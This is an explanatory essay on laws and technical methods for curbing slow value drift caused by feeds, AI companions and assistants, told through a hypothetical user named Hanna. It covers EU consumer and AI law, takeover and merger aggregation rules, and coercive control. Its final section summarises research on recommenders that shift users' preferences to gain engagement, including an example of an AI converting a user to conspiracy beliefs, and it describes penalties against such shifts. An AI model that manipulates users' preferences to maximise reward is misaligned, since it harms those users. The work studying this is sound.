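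These rules don't return money a player has already lost, but they make it easy for her to find out how much she has lost. German operators must show players their total stakes, wins and losses for the past 30 days each time they log in, and players must acknowledge the figures before they can play. An AI companion company could show Hanna her hours for the month in the same way, but it has no figure for how much her view of her friends has changed.

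## EU consumer and AI law: when does continued scrolling count as a decision?

EU consumer law can treat continuing to watch as a decision. Gambling rules apply to bets, deposits and limits, but most of what Hanna does on the video app is watch one clip after another, which involves nothing similar.

### The decision to keep using a service

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans business practices that distort how consumers behave. It relies on the concept of a "transactional decision", meaning any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right, including a decision to do nothing. The EU's Court of Justice read the concept broadly in its 2013 *Trento Sviluppo* judgment, holding that it includes a shopper's decision to enter a shop.

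The European Commission went further in its 2021 guidance on the directive. It treated capturing people's attention as a commercial practice, and gave scrolling through a feed as an example of a transactional decision to continue using a service. Courts don't have to follow this guidance, but the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2026, would put continued use into the legal text itself, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

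This lets a regulator act even though Hanna buys nothing. The regulator can also examine every evening of her year, whereas her 14-day right to withdraw covered only the first two weeks.

The directive's general test for unfairness is hard to apply to continued scrolling. To be unfair, a practice must fall short of professional diligence and be likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision that she would not otherwise have taken. Suppose that after each clip, a viewer has a 98% chance of watching another, and that autoplay raises this to 99%. She will then watch an average of 100 clips an evening instead of 50, which at 30 seconds a clip is 50 minutes instead of 25. Autoplay accounts for half her viewing, but it raises the chance of continuing after any particular clip by only one percentage point, so someone who examined her scrolls one at a time could not identify any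 that autoplay had probably caused.

A sensible regulator would judge a practice by its likely effect on consumers in general rather than examine each scroll separately, and the directive allows this because it applies to practices. If a company's own experiments show that autoplay doubles viewing time, that would be much better evidence than any single scroll. The phrase "would not otherwise have taken" also sets a baseline, which is what people would have done without the practice. A company can estimate this by withholding a feature from some users, called a holdout group, and comparing them with everyone else.

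But such a comparison would normally measure how long people watched. To detect value drift, the company would have to keep the holdout group away from the feature for many months and ask both groups about their values. The directive's test does not require this. A regulator could prove that autoplay had kept Hanna watching for an extra 150 hours a year without knowing whether it had changed her view of people who claim benefits.

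### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Its ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), borrows much of the directive's wording and has four conditions:

- The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
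- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Hanna's feed might fail the first condition. The second covers unintended effects, but the technique must still be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive, and ranking clips by watch time probably does not qualify. An assistant that openly gives one-sided advice is also hard to fit into any of these categories.

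The third condition is harder to meet for value drift in general. Coming to think that people in trouble mostly deserve it is not a decision, so a lawyer would have to find one that followed from it, such as Hanna's refusal in December to lend her brother any more money. The lawyer would then have to show that Hanna would have lent it if she had never used these systems, but a year of late shifts and unpaid loans might have led her to refuse anyway. Hanna would also be a poor witness, because she thinks she decided correctly and with all the facts.

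Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes harms that "may be accumulated over time", and the Commission's 2025 guidelines list cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors that make harm significant. So a court could add up a series of small harms. But neither the recital nor the article provides for adding up small influences that never lead to a decision.

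If continuing to scroll is a decision under consumer law, a court could perhaps avoid this problem by treating it as one under the AI Act too, since recital 29 describes the Act's ban as complementing the directive. A year of scrolling would then include thousands of decisions, and the recital would allow the court to add up the harm they caused. This reading is strained, and the court would still have to find that the system used a manipulative technique.

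The Act's next prohibition, Article 5(1)(b), bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't require the person to have made a decision, so it suits gradual change much better. But it protects only people with one of the listed vulnerabilities, so it probably doesn't cover a nurse who feels lonely after work.

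*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) points out that lawmakers did not write Article 5 with AI relationships in mind. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would require AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A regulator would not need to identify any decision by the child to apply this rule.

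Roeingh asks how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. In the four-week companion trial, distress at parting rose mainly in the last week, so a short test before launch would probably not be enough.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would let people switch off

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, though SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, notes that the directive's core principles would remain. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still agree on the text and may change it. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their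 operative provisions.

Article 17 would apply to services whose design is intended to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be expected to. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds of feature that adults could switch off:

- automatic play, or uninterrupted consumption without regular interruption points;
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity;
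- rewards for using the service at set times or more often;
- features that simulate personal relationships.

The first item covers the missing stopping points that make it hard to divide Hanna's evenings on the app into decisions. If she switched the feature off, she would regularly have to choose whether to continue. That could help, since the option to turn back was the most effective part of the one sec app's pause. Users could disable the features one by one or all together, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

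A breach of these rules would count as unfair in itself. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that an authority would not have to show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. This would make gradual value change easier to regulate, because a breach would depend on the service's design, and nobody would have to identify which scroll affected the user.

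The proposal does not define "compulsive" or "excessive". The National Law Review article suggests that a company's own data may settle the question, since a company that has tested and refined a feature to increase the time users spend can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the effect. Courts and regulators could also require companies to provide evidence of how a practice works and affects consumers, and could hold a refusal against them.

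The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, rejects the whole category. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech policy, says in a statement that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction (ITIF, 2026). He adds that a definition based on compulsive or excessive use could also cover books and television.

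Grady is right that the threshold is vague, and the word "addictive" may overstate the evidence. But people without a disorder can want to turn off autoplay, and an off switch is a mild remedy that requires no diagnosis. Addiction is also a poor guide to value drift, since seven weeks of ordinary use shifted opinions in the X experiment. The threshold concerns the design of the service, so Hanna would get the switch even if her 50 minutes an evening were not excessive.

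The switch would reach some of the influences on her but not others.

| Influence on Hanna | Could she switch it off under Article 17? |
|---|---|
| Clips that play one after another | Yes |
| The app's choice of clips about benefit cheats | No, personalised recommendation is not on the list |
| A companion that behaves like a friend | Yes, if the service meets the threshold |
| An assistant's slightly one-sided advice | Probably not, unless the assistant also simulates a relationship |

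The companion's place in the table depends on the scope of an exemption from Article 17. The first Legal 500 article describes companies under the KIDS Act, including AI companion providers, as exempt. The second Legal 500 article and the National Law Review account limit the exemption to practices concerning minors, so adults would keep the right to the switch.

It is less clear what would remain of a companion after its user switched off the simulated relationship. She would still have a chatbot but might lose what she came for, much as GPT-4o's users did, though unlike them she would have chosen the loss.

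The gap for recommendations matters more for Hanna's opinions, because the recommender determines what she sees, while autoplay affects how much she sees. The proposal largely leaves recommenders to the existing Digital Services Act. It does restrict advertising based on sensitive personal data, and its recitals extend this to recommendations that function as advertising, but a clip about benefit cheats is not normally an advertisement. The Commission would have the power to update Article 17 later, so it might close the gap without a new law.

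Before the proposal, DSA Observatory's policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had taken a wider approach, calling for a ban on design that structurally subordinates users' autonomy to a company's commercial interests. It argued that the law should address this root cause instead of isolated symptoms. Such a ban could cover the combined effect of a feed, but regulators would find it much harder to apply than a list of four features.

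### Off until the user agrees, or on until she objects

The main political dispute is about the default. Under the Commission's plan, the features would be on until an adult switched them off. The Social Democrats in the European Parliament want them off until the user explicitly consents, and want non-personalised recommendations by default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called the opt-out a "historic mistake". Liesbet Sommen, a Belgian Christian Democrat, asked why protection already proposed for children could not also apply to adults.

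The Commission had considered switching the features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission rejected this option partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wants stricter rules. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen defended the opt-out as proportionate and said that many consumers want these features.

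In the Commission's consultation, 70% of respondents favoured new binding rules on addictive design, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of respondents who supported EU action preferred an opt-in. These figures are weak evidence of public opinion, since people chose whether to respond. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) warns that the responses are not a representative sample.

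The two defaults differ in what happens when a user does nothing. With an opt-out, autoplay runs from Hanna's first evening until she looks for the switch. She will look only if she already thinks something is wrong, and value drift can make that less likely every month. The rule therefore leads to a decision only when users think to reconsider autoplay on their own.

With an opt-in, autoplay stays off until a user turns it on. Turning it on is an identifiable act with a date, and she does so before the feature can influence her. A rule could attach other protections to that act, such as a day's wait, a saved copy of her follow list or a short questionnaire about her values. Under an opt-out, a company could come close to this by showing every new user the switch at registration, but someone who skipped the screen would still get autoplay.

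The X experiment adds a reason to prefer a choice before exposure, because switching the algorithm off did not shift opinions back. If other features work the same way, a chance to refuse at the start is more useful than an off switch. That chance would come too late for existing users, who have already been exposed.

Virkkunen's point about what consumers want is a good reason to keep the features available, and an opt-in would do that, since users would only have to click to turn them on. A better argument for her side is that many people who would enjoy autoplay might never get round to turning it on. Most participants in the X experiment were using the default feed when they joined, which suggests that defaults are powerful, though nobody can tell how many preferred that feed and how many had left the setting alone.

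Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to turn the off switch into another cookie banner, with confusing settings and repeated choices that people come to resent. The comparison is awkward for her own side, because cookie banners ask people to opt in. A company that profits from autoplay would ask for consent in the first minute, when a new user wants to get started and will press the most prominent button. The proposal would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, which might at least stop a company from asking again every evening after a user has refused.

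Even a careful choice in January would not have protected Hanna for long. She would have agreed to autoplay, and nobody could have told her that by December she would think differently about her brother. Like the sales rules, an opt-in requires one decision at the start and then lets the influence continue indefinitely.

The same proposal has stricter rules for paid subscriptions. A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the company sent a reminder and the consumer expressly agreed. The company would also have to remind the consumer between a month and 14 days before a contract of six months or more renewed automatically. For shorter contracts, the reminder would be due at least a week before the renewal that took the total to six months, or before the tenth renewal if that came sooner. Hanna would therefore get a reminder about a subscription costing a few euros a month, but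 not about a feature she had used every evening since January.

Some critics would rather not depend on users' choices. *Europe protects children online. Who protects everyone else?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues for banning autoplay and infinite scroll for adults as well. It also argues for extending to adults a rule in the proposed KIDS Act that requires high-risk providers to show that their services are safe. Hanna would then not have to notice anything. But people who use these features without harm would lose them, and a company could meet the burden of proof with a short study that missed slow effects.

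### Unprofiled feeds, and the cases against TikTok and Meta

Unlike the new proposal, the existing Digital Services Act lets users turn off personalised recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, which means using people's personal data to predict things such as their interests. For example, a feed could show the most popular clips in a country. This is also an opt-out, because the Act lets platforms start everyone on the profiled version. The Social Democrats want the unprofiled feed to be the default.

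The Act also imposes a duty that does not depend on users' choices. The same large platforms must assess the serious risks their services pose, including to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. They must do this at least once a year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A regulator can therefore judge a service as a whole, without identifying a moment when any user made a decision.

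The Commission has used this duty against addictive design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Act (European Commission, 2026). It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective screen-time breaks. In July it made a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram, according to Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

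The findings are preliminary, so the companies can still examine the Commission's evidence, reply to it and offer changes before the Commission decides whether they have broken the law. If it decides that they have, it can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Both cases group recommendations with autoplay and notifications as part of the same problem, so they are closer to Hanna's situation than the list in Article 17 is. But they focus on compulsive use and its effect on wellbeing, and a person's values can change while she sleeps well and feels fine. The yearly assessments could in principle cover such changes, but the Act sets no baseline for measuring them, so a platform could choose a new one every year.

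## Laws that treat many small acts as one: takeovers, mergers and coercive control

Lawmakers had to deal with small steps that add up long before feeds became a concern. An investor can gain control of a company a few shares at a time, so UK takeover rules look at the investor's total holding. Two companies can split a large merger into small deals, and EU merger law counts together those that fall within a set period. A man can control his partner's life without doing anything that police would recognise as a crime on its own, so the offence of coercive control in England and Wales covers the pattern of his behaviour.

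### Reaching 30% of the votes

The UK Takeover Code protects shareholders when control of their company changes hands. Under Rule 9, a buyer whose shares carry 30% or more of the votes must make a cash offer for all the remaining shares, according to Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code*. The rule applies to shares acquired "whether by a series of transactions over a period of time or not", in the wording given by Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2008).

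Suppose an investor buys 0.1% of a company's votes every week. After 299 weeks she has 29.9% and doesn't have to make the other shareholders an offer. In week 300, nearly six years after she started, she buys another 0.1%, which brings her to 30%, and she must offer to buy the other 70%. Her last purchase was no larger than the rest, and nobody has to show that it gave her control.

This works like the baseline rule for Hanna's scores, with a holding of zero as the baseline. The investor can't reset the baseline, and purchases count no matter how old they are. Holdings are also easy to track because companies keep registers of their shareholders.

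Between 30% and 50%, any further purchase that increases her voting power also triggers the duty. Small purchases therefore trigger it only once her total is high. This rule would be hard to adapt to changes in values, because measurement error alone would often trigger the duty.

The offer gives every other shareholder a decision point, at which they can sell or stay under the new controller. It doesn't reverse anything, since the investor keeps her shares. Her earlier purchases can also affect the offer price, because the Code uses a "look-back period" to set the minimum, as the Takeover Panel's *Miscellaneous Code amendments* (2021) explains.

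Three allies who each bought 12% of a company could together control it while each staying well below the threshold. The Code prevents this by adding up the holdings of people "acting in concert", meaning those who cooperate to gain or strengthen control. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Takeover Panel extends concert party rules to funds and their investors*, the Panel, which administers the Code, usually agrees with a bidder on who belongs to the bidder's group.

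### Deals within two years

Companies planning a merger with an EU dimension, which depends mainly on their turnover, must generally notify the European Commission before they carry it out, according to legalblog.ie's *Mergers & Concentrations [EU]*. They could try to avoid this by selling a business in pieces. Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains that, to prevent this, Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation treats two or more deals between the same parties within two years as one when calculating turnover. The combined deal takes the date of the last one, so the first purchase still counts as new even if the companies completed it 20 months earlier.

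In a simplified example, a company must notify the Commission once the parts of a rival it has bought within two years have a combined turnover of €250 million. The company buys three parts, each with a turnover of €100 million. If it buys them in months 0, 10 and 20, the third purchase brings the total to €300 million and the company must notify. If it buys them in months 0, 13 and 26, no two-year period includes all three, so the total never passes €200 million and the duty never applies. A rule that adds up changes in values only within a fixed period misses slow drift in the same way.

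The two-year rule saves the Commission from having to prove that the deals belonged together. Where Article 5(2) doesn't apply, several deals count as one only if none would have gone ahead without the others and the same company ends up in control. The law firm Willkie describes a ruling confirming that such interdependence alone is not enough. Under Article 5(2), the Commission needs only the names of the parties, the dates and the turnover, which are all in the companies' contracts and accounts. That is a useful precedent for gradual influence, because no clip in Hanna's feed depends on her watching any other, and perhaps nobody planned the series.

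### A pattern of behaviour between people who are close

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which applies in England and Wales, makes controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime. The prosecution must prove four things:

- The accused behaved in this way repeatedly or continuously.
- The two people were personally connected, for example as partners, former partners or relatives.
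- The behaviour had a serious effect on the victim.
- The accused knew or ought to have known that it would.

A "serious effect" means that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed her usual daily activities. An accused person who caused no fear of violence has a defence if he believed he was acting in the victim's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

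The Act doesn't set a period in which the acts must occur. According to Procedures Online's *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, a single act isn't enough, and neither are acts several years apart.

| | Takeover Code | Merger Regulation | Section 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Votes held by a buyer and her allies | Turnover of businesses sold between the same parties | Controlling or coercive acts by one person towards another |
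| Period | No limit | Two years | Not fixed |
| Who has the record | The company and the buyer | The parties to the deals | Often only the victim, in messages or a diary |
| What follows | An offer to buy everyone else's shares | Notice to the Commission before the deal goes ahead | Prosecution |

### Proving a pattern

Police and prosecutors now use the offence far more than they did at first. Police recorded 4,246 cases in 2016/17 and 43,774 in 2022/23 (Barlow and Walklate, 2025, *Learning Lessons from the Criminalisation of Coercive and Controlling Behaviour*). Charges rose from 198 in 2016 to 4,955 in 2024 (Crown Prosecution Service, *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*). Some of the increase in recorded cases is probably due to a change in the counting rules from 2018/19, under which officers had to record coercive control as well as any more serious related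 offence.

Most reports of coercive control still don't lead to a charge. Jenny Wiltshire, a criminal solicitor, estimates that about 10% do, based on the 2024 charges and 49,557 police reports in the year to March 2025. The periods differ, so this is approximate. The Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* (2021) found a charge rate of 6% for 2018/19, half the rate for domestic abuse offences overall. In another 35% of cases, the victim supported action but police could not gather enough evidence.

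One reason is that police tend to look for incidents. Barlow and Walklate studied three forces between 2016 and 2023. In the first, they judged that at least 87% of assaults causing actual bodily harm between partners could also have been recorded as coercive control. Officers in the most recent study understood the offence better, but physical danger still influenced whether they made an arrest. The Home Office review cites a training programme that was followed by a 41% increase in arrests, which faded after about eight months.

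Even a good record may not lead to a charge. The same review describes cases in which police submitted diaries, harassing messages and detailed statements, but prosecutors took no further action. The cases that led to a charge had evidence such as previous convictions, an admission of guilt, an injury or a tracking device. Prosecutors therefore seem to have relied partly on the kind of separate, provable event that the new offence was supposed to make less important.

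Victims can also take years to see the pattern. One woman told the CPS that she had long thought she was being "overly dramatic", and that she understood what had happened only after she reported it and saw the list of charges. Listing many small acts together can evidently help the person they affected, but it helped this woman because she already felt that something was wrong. Hanna might read a list of everything her feed had shown her and agree with it.

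### Telling abuse from ordinary influence

The CPS says that "small things" can add up to a crime, such as telling a partner how to dress or making her feel guilty for seeing friends. Many people have done one of these things without being abusers. The Home Office review cites a legal scholar, Hamilton, who worries that the offence has no closed list of harmful acts and lets the state interfere in relationships where the balance of power shifts for many reasons. Wiltshire says a common defence in cases arising from a bitter break-up is that both people behaved equally badly and neither seriously affected the other's daily life.

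Hardcastle and Atkinson, in *A reflection on 10 years of the offence of controlling and coercive behaviour*, argue that the offence had to be broad to cover subtle abuse, and that its real limit is often the other things the prosecution must prove about the behaviour. Much of that limit comes from the requirement that the behaviour have a serious effect on the victim, which is also one of the hardest things to prove. Critics in the Home Office review say that this requirement makes prosecution impossible without the victim's support and penalises victims who cope well.

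Scotland's 2018 law doesn't require proof that the victim suffered harm. The court considers the accused's behaviour and state of mind instead. This makes a pattern easier to prosecute, but it also makes it harder for the court to distinguish an abusive partner from an overbearing one.

### Three companies and one user

These laws concern shares, businesses and close relationships, so applying them to AI influence is an analogy. The analogy is still a useful test because Hanna's feed, companion and adviser belong to three different companies in this example.

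Suppose the feed accounts for 0.008 of her weekly 0.02 SD, the companion for 0.007 and the adviser for 0.005. The table uses the thresholds from the earlier example.

| Source of the change | In 13 weeks (threshold 0.2 SD) | In 52 weeks (threshold 0.5 SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 0.10 SD | 0.42 SD |
| Companion | 0.09 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Adviser | 0.07 SD | 0.26 SD |
| All three | 0.26 SD | 1.04 SD |

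If a regulator applied the thresholds to each company separately, none of them would have to do anything, although Hanna's total exceeds both.

**A threshold on the total.** A takeover rule needs a quantity that someone can count. Votes work well because two 10% stakes always make 20%. Influences may not add up this way. If the companion leads Hanna to see less of her friends, fewer people will question what the adviser tells her, and the adviser's advice may have more effect. Each product might be fairly harmless on its own. A holdout group would show a product's average effect, but not how much of Hanna's change it caused.

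The regulator could avoid this problem by measuring only Hanna. Her score covers every influence on her, so she would still trigger the baseline rule in week 26. But the score would not show who should respond, and it would also include the effects of her late shifts and her brother's unpaid loans. The rule on acting in concert helps only if the companies cooperate with each other. It might cover a single owner of the feed and the companion, or two companies that shared her data to keep her using both. It would not cover three companies that had never spoken to each other.

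One answer is to give each of them a light duty, such as showing Hanna the measured change and making it easy for her to leave. The adviser's owner might object that most of the change came from elsewhere. Takeover law has a comparable problem in companies where some shares carry extra votes. If those votes disappear, another shareholder's percentage of the votes can cross 30% without a purchase. The Takeover Panel's *Dual Class Share Structures IPOs and Share Buybacks* (2025) describes a proposal to treat this as an acquisition but normally waive the duty to make an offer. An expensive duty is hard to justify for a shareholder who did nothing to cross the threshold. Showing a user her own results costs so little that a company could reasonably be required to do it without proof of exactly how much of the change it caused.

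Article 5(2) adds up deals between the same parties, so a rule modelled on it would count Hanna's dealings with each company separately. If she moved to a new companion app in July, the count would restart at zero, even though she would keep her changed values.

The merger rule is better suited to product updates, because one company is responsible and every update has a date. A rule could treat all updates within two years as one release, made on the date of the last update. It could also require the company to compare the newest version with the one it offered before the first update. But the rule would apply to only one product at a time.

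**A course of conduct.** Section 76 would not cover any of the three companies, because none of them is Hanna's partner or relative. A new law could drop that condition, but it would still need an effect that a court could recognise. Hanna feels no fear, alarm or distress. She sees less of her friends, which a court could verify, but people do that for many reasons and she doesn't mind. If the law counted her harsher view of people in trouble as the harm, a court would have to decide which moral opinions amount to damage, and most people would rightly be uneasy about giving it that power.

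A law closer to Scotland's would avoid this by judging conduct, so nobody would have to prove that Hanna was distressed. If a companion answered every goodbye with an appeal to guilt, the company's logs would record each occasion, which is far better evidence than most victims of coercive control can offer. China's ban on making dependence a goal of a companion service already comes close to such a law. But a feed that shows people more of what they watch doesn't become abusive through repetition, and neither does an adviser that slightly favours its user. The law would therefore reach at most one of Hanna's three companies, and only if its companion behaved badly.

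Under section 76, a person "ought to know" what a reasonable person with the same information would know. A company that had never measured its effect on users' values might therefore have a good defence, so a law for AI companies would also need to require that measurement.

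## A recommender trained to avoid shifting its users' preferences

Before releasing a product, a company could estimate how it would change its users, and then train it to change them less. Researchers have developed a way to do this for recommender systems, at least in simulation. Because the method restricts the software, it could protect a user who never makes a decision and never notices a change.

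### Why changing the user can pay

A recommender's policy is its rule for picking what to show next, based on what the user has seen and chosen so far. Companies traditionally trained policies to get the next click. A growing number reward engagement over a longer period, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that favours whatever leads to the highest total reward.

Suppose a video app gets 6 points of engagement a week from Hanna by showing her videos that suit her present tastes. Clips about benefit cheats get only 4 points a week at first, but after ten weeks she has acquired a taste for them and they get 9. The clips produce less engagement over ten weeks (40 points against 60) but more over a year (418 against 312), so training on the yearly total would favour them. The app can make Hanna dislike benefit claimants without any engineer wanting this or knowing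 that it is happening.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences produce more engagement than others, perhaps because there is more content to satisfy them or because they are stronger. An ordinary engagement score is also the same whether the recommender found something the user liked or changed what she liked.

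When the paper was written, nobody had measured how far real recommenders did this. The X experiment did not test whether shifting users' opinions increased engagement.

An obvious remedy is to shorten the period that counts. In the example, the clips about cheats increase engagement only from week 17, so training on three months of engagement would not favour them. But a short period can also leave out later harms. A system that counts only today's clicks will favour clickbait, even though clickbait loses the user's trust later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason YouTube explored longer periods.

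### From clicks to a forecast

The 2022 method starts with logs of what users saw and chose. A neural network takes one user's history and estimates her current preferences. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a formula in which a user is more likely to choose an item the better it fits her preferences. They then train the network until its estimates, put through the formula, predict the choices people made.

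The researchers forecast the effect of a new policy without trying it on real users. The policy chooses a list of items for a simulated user, and the network predicts which one she picks. The researchers add that choice to her history, and the network estimates her preferences again. They repeat this many times and average the results.

A second version uses later choices to estimate what a user preferred at the start. That would be valuable in Hanna's case, since nobody recorded what she cared about in January. But it can recover only preferences that affected her clicks. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" explain behaviour from moment to moment and are poorly suited to long-term preferences. The system could forecast that Hanna will watch more clips about benefit cheats without forecasting what she will think she owes her brother.

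### Safe shifts and the penalty

People's preferences change anyway, so the forecast needs a baseline. The researchers choose "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from them as suspect. They don't try to define a good change.

Their first safe shift is no change at all. The second is a "natural" shift, ideally the way a user's preferences would develop if she could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can observe that either, so they forecast how her preferences would develop if she saw a random selection instead.

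They then train the recommender to make the following total as large as possible, on average:

Σₜ [ *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *ν*₁(*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*u*₀) − *ν*₂(*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*n*ₜ) ]

- *t* is the time step, and Σₜ means adding up over all the steps.
- *x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t*, written as a list of numbers that describe its features.
- *u*ₜ is a list of the same length that gives her preferences at step *t* under this recommender.
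- *u*₀ is her preferences at the start.
- *n*ₜ is the preferences she would have had at step *t* after a natural shift.
- The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives the engagement value of an item for someone with those preferences.
- *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ are the weights on the two penalties.

The first term is ordinary engagement. Each bracket measures how much more the user values the item now than she would with her starting preferences or her natural ones.

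In an invented example, Hanna's preferences over two features, cooking and benefit cheats, are (0.6, 0.2) in January and would shift naturally to (0.5, 0.3) by December. The table compares two policies at a single step in December, when one shows her a clip about cheats and the other a clip about cooking.

| | Policy that pushes cheats | Policy that keeps to cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences in December | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.2) |
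| Value of the clip by those preferences | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Value by her January preferences | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value by her natural preferences | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Score with both weights at ⅓ | 0.47 | 0.60 |

On engagement alone, the first policy scores higher, 0.9 to 0.7. The penalties reduce its score to 0.9 − ⅓(0.7) − ⅓(0.6), or about 0.47, so the second policy then scores higher.

If both weights were below 0.2, though, the first policy would again have the best score. The penalty lowers a policy's score for shifting Hanna's preferences, but a recommender will still shift them if the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. A company that chose its own weights could comply with a rule requiring such a penalty and change its recommendations very little.

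The penalty also covers less than its name suggests. It compares how much people value the items they pick, so a change in Hanna that doesn't affect those values is not penalized. The expression in brackets can also be negative, which rewards the recommender for showing her things she used to like more than she does now.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so they could check its estimates against the true preferences. They represented preferences as directions on a circle, and the users' preferences started at around 130°. As in a model from economics, users gradually adopted whatever preferences their feed made easy to satisfy. Their choices were more predictable when their preferences were near 80°, and even more predictable near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting preferences toward those directions.

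With random content, the users drifted towards 80°. The recommender trained on long-term engagement moved them to the other side, towards 270°, and the one trained on the next click did the same less strongly. The table shows total engagement per user over a simulated run, valued under three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
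| Next click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Next click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its content had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. With the penalty, the content had positive value by that measure, but engagement fell by 30%. The researchers call this reduction slight, though few companies would agree. The penalized system's content scored 6.21 under users' initial preferences and 5.28 under their current ones, so the system was earning a bonus for showing people what they used to like.

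Those recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would want to avoid experimenting on people with a system that might manipulate them, so the researchers also trained recommenders using only the network's forecasts. The penalized recommender's three scores again had a much higher total, 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalized one.

The forecasts were less reliable for auditing. The network gave the unpenalized recommender a total score of 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It estimated the content's value under natural preferences at +1.48, but the true value was −1.83. The network still ranked the two systems correctly, so a company could use it to choose between them, but a regulator who relied on its estimate would have thought the worse system much safer than it was.

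The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would help the recommender, which may not be true of every real platform. Real people also change for reasons that have little to do with their feed, and learning to predict those changes might take far more data. The formula for how people choose is another weak point. The estimates held up when the formula was somewhat wrong, but got worse as the errors grew.

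### A rule that needs nothing from the user

A cooling-off rule takes effect only when someone signs, asks or clicks. The penalty applies during training to the recommender's whole course of action, so no single recommendation has to be harmful enough to trigger it. One of its comparisons is with the user's starting preferences, so it also covers slow drift that a step rule would miss.

The default is also better for her than the one under the sales rules, because she keeps this protection if she does nothing. The penalty doesn't impose a delay, and if it works, there is little to restore.

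If it fails, however, Hanna can't tell, because she never sees the weights or the baseline, and a company could change either in an update. A holdout group would be an independent check, because the company could compare the forecast of a natural shift with what happened to people who saw a random selection. The method also comes too late for people changed by an earlier recommender, unless the company can work out what they were like before.

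### Past, present and final preferences

The 2022 paper uses two baselines because neither is quite right. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues examine the choice of baseline more systematically. They model a person as having a reward function, which scores everything the AI might do and which the AI's actions can change. They ask which version of that function should be used to score the AI's actions.

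In one example, an AI can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once he believes in the conspiracies, he scores more such content at +100.

Suppose the AI goes by Bob's current preferences at each step, roughly as a recommender does when it counts clicks. Converting him loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. Going by his final preferences is worse, because his initial objections never count and converting him earns points immediately. The researchers compare this with training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its replies, which can reward flattery.

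Training the AI to satisfy Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out ordinary. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the AI's best policy is to keep him that way, and to convert him again if he loses interest. The researchers call this lock-in. Asking him every few months what he wants might not help, since he would probably ask for more conspiracies.

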